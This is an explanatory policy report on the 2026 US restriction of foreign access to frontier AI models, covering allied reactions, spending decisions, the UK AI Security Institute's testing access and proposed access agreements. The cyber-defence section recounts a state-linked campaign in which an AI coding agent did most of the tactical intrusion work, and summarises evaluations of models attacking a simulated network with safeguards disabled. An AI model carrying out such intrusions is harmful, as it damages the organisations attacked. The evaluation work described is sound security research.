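The June 2026 cut-off alarmed America's allies, but it explains few of their later spending decisions. The clearest reported effect on a government's purchases was in France. Cooperation on AI safety suffered more from a White House request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic not give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI, until American officials had tested them. The White House reportedly dropped the request less than three weeks after the press revealed it.

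### What allied politicians said

Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, wrote on 13 June that the world's most advanced AI model "got switched off by a foreign government" while British researchers were studying it and British hospitals were piloting it. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes the post along with reactions from other countries. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but it would be a mistake to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify".

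Two members of the European Parliament, neither speaking for a national government, were blunter. Christophe Grudler of France said the United States had shown it held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies. Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands said Europe needed its own language models or would "face digital colonization".

President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The European Union had just lost access to Anthropic's Mythos, days after the company offered it in early June following weeks of negotiation (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). In remarks quoted by The National (2026), European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen still avoided criticising Washington and appealed to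 a mutual interest in making sure that "our citizens and companies can safely use the best AI models".

The British government also avoided a public quarrel. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to have both models before their release, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

National leaders and von der Leyen were more guarded than the legislators, probably because they were trying to get access back. Their private views may have been harsher. Andrea Renda, who studies AI policy at a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and upset". But Renda is an outside expert, and none of the six governments put it that way in public.

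### Which decisions came from the cut-off?

A government's decision is good evidence of lost trust if officials made it after 12 June, had not already planned it and gave the cut-off as a reason. Most candidate decisions do not meet all three conditions.

| Place | Decision | Link to the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| France | Replace the American company Palantir's software with a French product | Officials reportedly cited the cut-off |
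| Britain | £1.6 billion for AI companies and hardware | Planned earlier |
| Britain | Another £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | None stated |
| European Union | A package of laws and plans for "technological sovereignty" | Probably planned earlier |
| Canada | Up to C$240 million for Cohere's computing | Promised in 2024 |

France's decision to replace Palantir is the best evidence of damaged trust, although Tom's Hardware takes it from a Reuters report. Palantir sells data-analysis software and doesn't build frontier models, so the decision suggests that distrust had spread to other American suppliers. But France announced it while the June restrictions were still in force, less than three weeks after they began, and officials could hardly have chosen a replacement that quickly. The cut-off probably gave them another argument for a change they already wanted.

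In Britain, the minister cited the £1.6 billion only four days after the order. Of that, £500 million was for a fund that had started investing in British AI companies in April, and the other £1.1 billion was for a hardware plan that includes a national supercomputer due in 2030. The £500 million in the latest Budget came after the cut-off, but the government presented it as protection against cyberattacks and did not mention access to American models.

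The EU's package includes an open-source strategy and a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentions the package alongside a plan for a "fully sovereign" British model by a coalition of companies that includes the arms maker BAE Systems. RUSI thinks the cut-off strengthened the push for such projects. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that either project began because of the cut-off.

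Companies may have reacted faster than governments. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told The Verge that American companies were hurrying to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He did not name the companies. Such contracts are usually private, so allied companies and agencies could also have signed them without announcing it.

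### The argument from cyber defence

*Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026) makes the fullest case that the cut-off exposed a security problem for allies. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, both of the University of Surrey, argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. An ally can now lose that access through an American order, while its attackers may keep theirs by abusing ordinary accounts or downloading open-weight models. The ally would then have to defend itself without the best AI against attackers using AI that is nearly as good.

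Woodward and Rogoyski's evidence on attack starts with a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and stealing passwords, though only a few intrusions succeeded. They also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which ran models through a simulated attack on a company. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier, at about £65 an attempt, but no public model finished the whole attack.

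A third piece of evidence comes from a test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July. AISI tested it together with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed all 32 steps | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
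| Full control of a program, out of 41 recent software flaws | 0 | 20 on average |

These results support the claims that attackers can download a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network by itself, and that a defender restricted to open models would be well behind the frontier. But the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary attacker with a paid account would get less help from them than the figures suggest.

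The evidence on defence is thinner. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for its developers to fix it before attackers could use it. IBM found that organisations that used security AI extensively saved an average of over $2 million per data breach. Neither example shows that defenders need the latest model. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, doesn't require it.

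They also do not identify an attack that succeeded because an ally had lost Fable 5 or Mythos 5. They say the danger lies mostly in the future, because basic failings such as unpatched software still cause most break-ins. They acknowledge that much of their evidence on AI-run attacks comes from one company, Anthropic, reporting on the misuse of its own model, and that they are generalising from a single cut-off. The paper is therefore more convincing as a warning about dependence than as an estimate of the harm caused by 18 days without the models.

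Most countries cannot realistically respond by building a rival model. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the cost of a leading training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a cheaper option, in which a government keeps copies of open-weight models on its own computers, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The government would regularly practise switching its important systems to these models, and would also use at least two outside suppliers. They point out that a June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gives American security agencies similar advice about using several suppliers.

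Countries relying on this backup would have to plan for hardware too, because a saved copy of the model is useless without chips to run it. Kimi K3's maker recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. In July, the Trump administration was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, so an ally that gets these models through American cloud companies could lose both its main model and its backup through decisions in Washington.

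### Selling American AI to allies

In July 2025, President Trump created the American AI Exports Program to sell allies complete packages of infrastructure, models and tools. Selected companies get faster export licence reviews, priority for federal credit and help from American diplomats. Eleven months later, his administration stopped foreigners from using two of the best American models.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the administration, told Axios that the order showed the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant to decision makers in the U.S. government". An unnamed industry source said foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* also quotes Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, who worried about the government "picking winners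 and losers" among American companies.

The White House replied that it was balancing innovation with national security. The two policies can be compatible in principle, because a government can sell most of its AI abroad and hold back a model it considers dangerous. But an ally buying a package would want to know beforehand which models Washington might withdraw and why. The June letter contained no published test and no exemption for allies.

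Applications to the programme closed on 30 June, the same day Commerce lifted the controls, so any company considering an application had to decide while the order was still in force or had only just ended. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy thought that joining still had benefits and that the order could prove a "one-off", but he expected companies to plan for part of a package becoming unavailable.

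If allies do look elsewhere, Chinese companies are the most likely to gain. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned that the American limits could help Chinese rivals win foreign sales. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from China's Alibaba. But a country may choose Qwen because it is free to download and adapt, so its popularity is weak evidence that the June order caused distrust.

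### Did Britain's safety institute lose access?

The order's wording would have barred AISI from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it covered every foreigner and had no exception for friendly governments. Chatham House also counts foreign safety institutes among those affected by the American restrictions. But no public statement settles whether AISI lost access in June or kept it under a separate arrangement. Either way, the order did not affect the tests AISI had already run before the release.

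AISI does not appear to have been among the partners that Commerce exempted on 26 June, all of which were American, according to Chatham House. A British engineer at Anthropic, whom the exemption covered, could therefore use Mythos 5 before a British government evaluator had any clear right to.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had Mythos 5 again by July. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) lists the model among those in cybersecurity evaluations that month. AISI and CAISI also published a joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, so they were working together about three weeks after the controls ended. The test is good evidence that their working relationship survived, but it provides little evidence about access to American models, because Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3.

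The more serious problem for AISI began on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The *Financial Times*, which broke the story, reported that comparable American organisations had access. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

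Anthropic did not explain the decision, but it had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to include international partners. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from AISI. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

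If the official was right about the policy, it probably explains why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. But the Cabinet Office said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September, which is consistent with the policy if American officials had finished with that model first. A rule about who tests first can still do harm, because if the American review ends a day before launch, foreign testers have no time to find a flaw that the developer could fix before release.

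On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with Washington. The change removed an obstacle, but AISI still depends on labs sharing their models voluntarily, and the October report doesn't show whether they resumed doing so for their next releases.

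The European Union waited longer for Mythos 5. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received the model in September, after Anthropic had released a newer version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Public accounts deal mainly with Britain and the EU, so it is unclear what happened to safety institutes elsewhere.

### Will the damage last?

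The main evidence that the damage was small is that access returned quickly. Anyone abroad could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, AISI was testing Mythos 5 that month, and the October reversal restored Britain's chance to test early. The 26 June exemption is weaker evidence, because the partners it helped were American.

Allies also have few alternatives to American models. All 50 of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from the United States or China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so a government that gave up American models would have to accept weaker European or Canadian ones or rely on China. American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they too have reason to keep these customers. But allies don't necessarily trust Washington, since a government may keep buying a product it no longer considers reliable if nothing else is as good.

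Those who think the precedent matters more than the 18 days can point to satellite navigation. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It could still deny the service in a crisis after that, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI access could lead to the same duplication, because allies never fully trust a promise that another government can break.

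The comparison with Galileo is limited because its satellites can provide a similar service for decades, whereas a country that built a leading AI model would have to spend far more on the next one within a year or two. Fear of another cut-off is therefore more likely to make allies buy backups than build a full replacement.

Events after June favour the argument about precedent. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was still dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The September request restricted an ally's testers without a formal order. RUSI had warned in June that a government "can also" command what labs offer voluntarily, but by autumn Washington seemed able to get much of the same result by asking.

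That doesn't show allied trust has collapsed. Britain continued to test models with American officials, and no major ally is known to have stopped buying American AI. But allies now have to allow for losing a model overnight, and British testers now know that their early access depends on Washington as well as on the labs.

### Could an agreement guarantee access?

Within days of the cut-off, G7 leaders discussed a first proposal, which would let a limited number of "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the ban, according to three diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Macron led talks on the idea with the heads of AI companies. In their joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination and asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs,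 as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports. RUSI concluded that the summit had settled nothing about access.

Even a working scheme might not have prevented another cut-off. It would have determined which countries were admitted, but Washington might still have been free to remove them. Commerce kept that power over the partners it exempted in June.

Woodward and Rogoyski deal with revocation more directly. They want allied governments to negotiate standing guarantees like those for energy and defence supplies. Under these, Washington would publish its reasons for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, exempt their essential users and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. They also suggest that labs prepare a way to keep serving allied cyber defenders while cutting off everyone else. Such a system would have helped in June, when Anthropic had to turn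 off its models for everyone.

Such a promise would be hard to enforce. An American president who believed a model was helping an enemy would probably restrict it whatever an agreement said, and few presidents would accept a treaty that forbade this. Advance notice and exemptions are more realistic than an absolute guarantee. A few days' warning would let a hospital or power company move to a backup, and an exemption for AISI would let it help check whether a flaw was as serious as officials feared.

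RUSI notes that Microsoft pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European services. A similar promise from an AI lab would give customers some reassurance, but the lab would probably have to obey the order during the case.

Britain's planned "Manchester Compact" has a different purpose. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for it on 30 November 2026 and wants countries to agree on it in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. Burnham's main concern is that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the plan has four parts:

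- people can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four deals with a government cutting off its allies. The third comes closest, because independent experts need access to a model before they can check it. But it doesn't specify whether a foreign government's testers would count as independent experts, or whether the developer's home government could make them wait. The fourth might even support a cut-off, since the US government justified the June order as a way to keep dangerous abilities from hostile users.

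AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, so the plan could still become more specific. A rule that gave several countries' institutes early access to the same model would address the dispute of September 2026, though businesses and hospitals would need separate guarantees. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this international agreement before introducing its own AI law. A British law could require developers to submit their models to AISI before selling them in Britain, but it couldn't stop Washington from forbidding developers to submit them.

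Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that can't afford a testing body of their own. Those governments would then depend on AISI's access to American models, which Washington restricted and then restored within a few weeks in autumn 2026.
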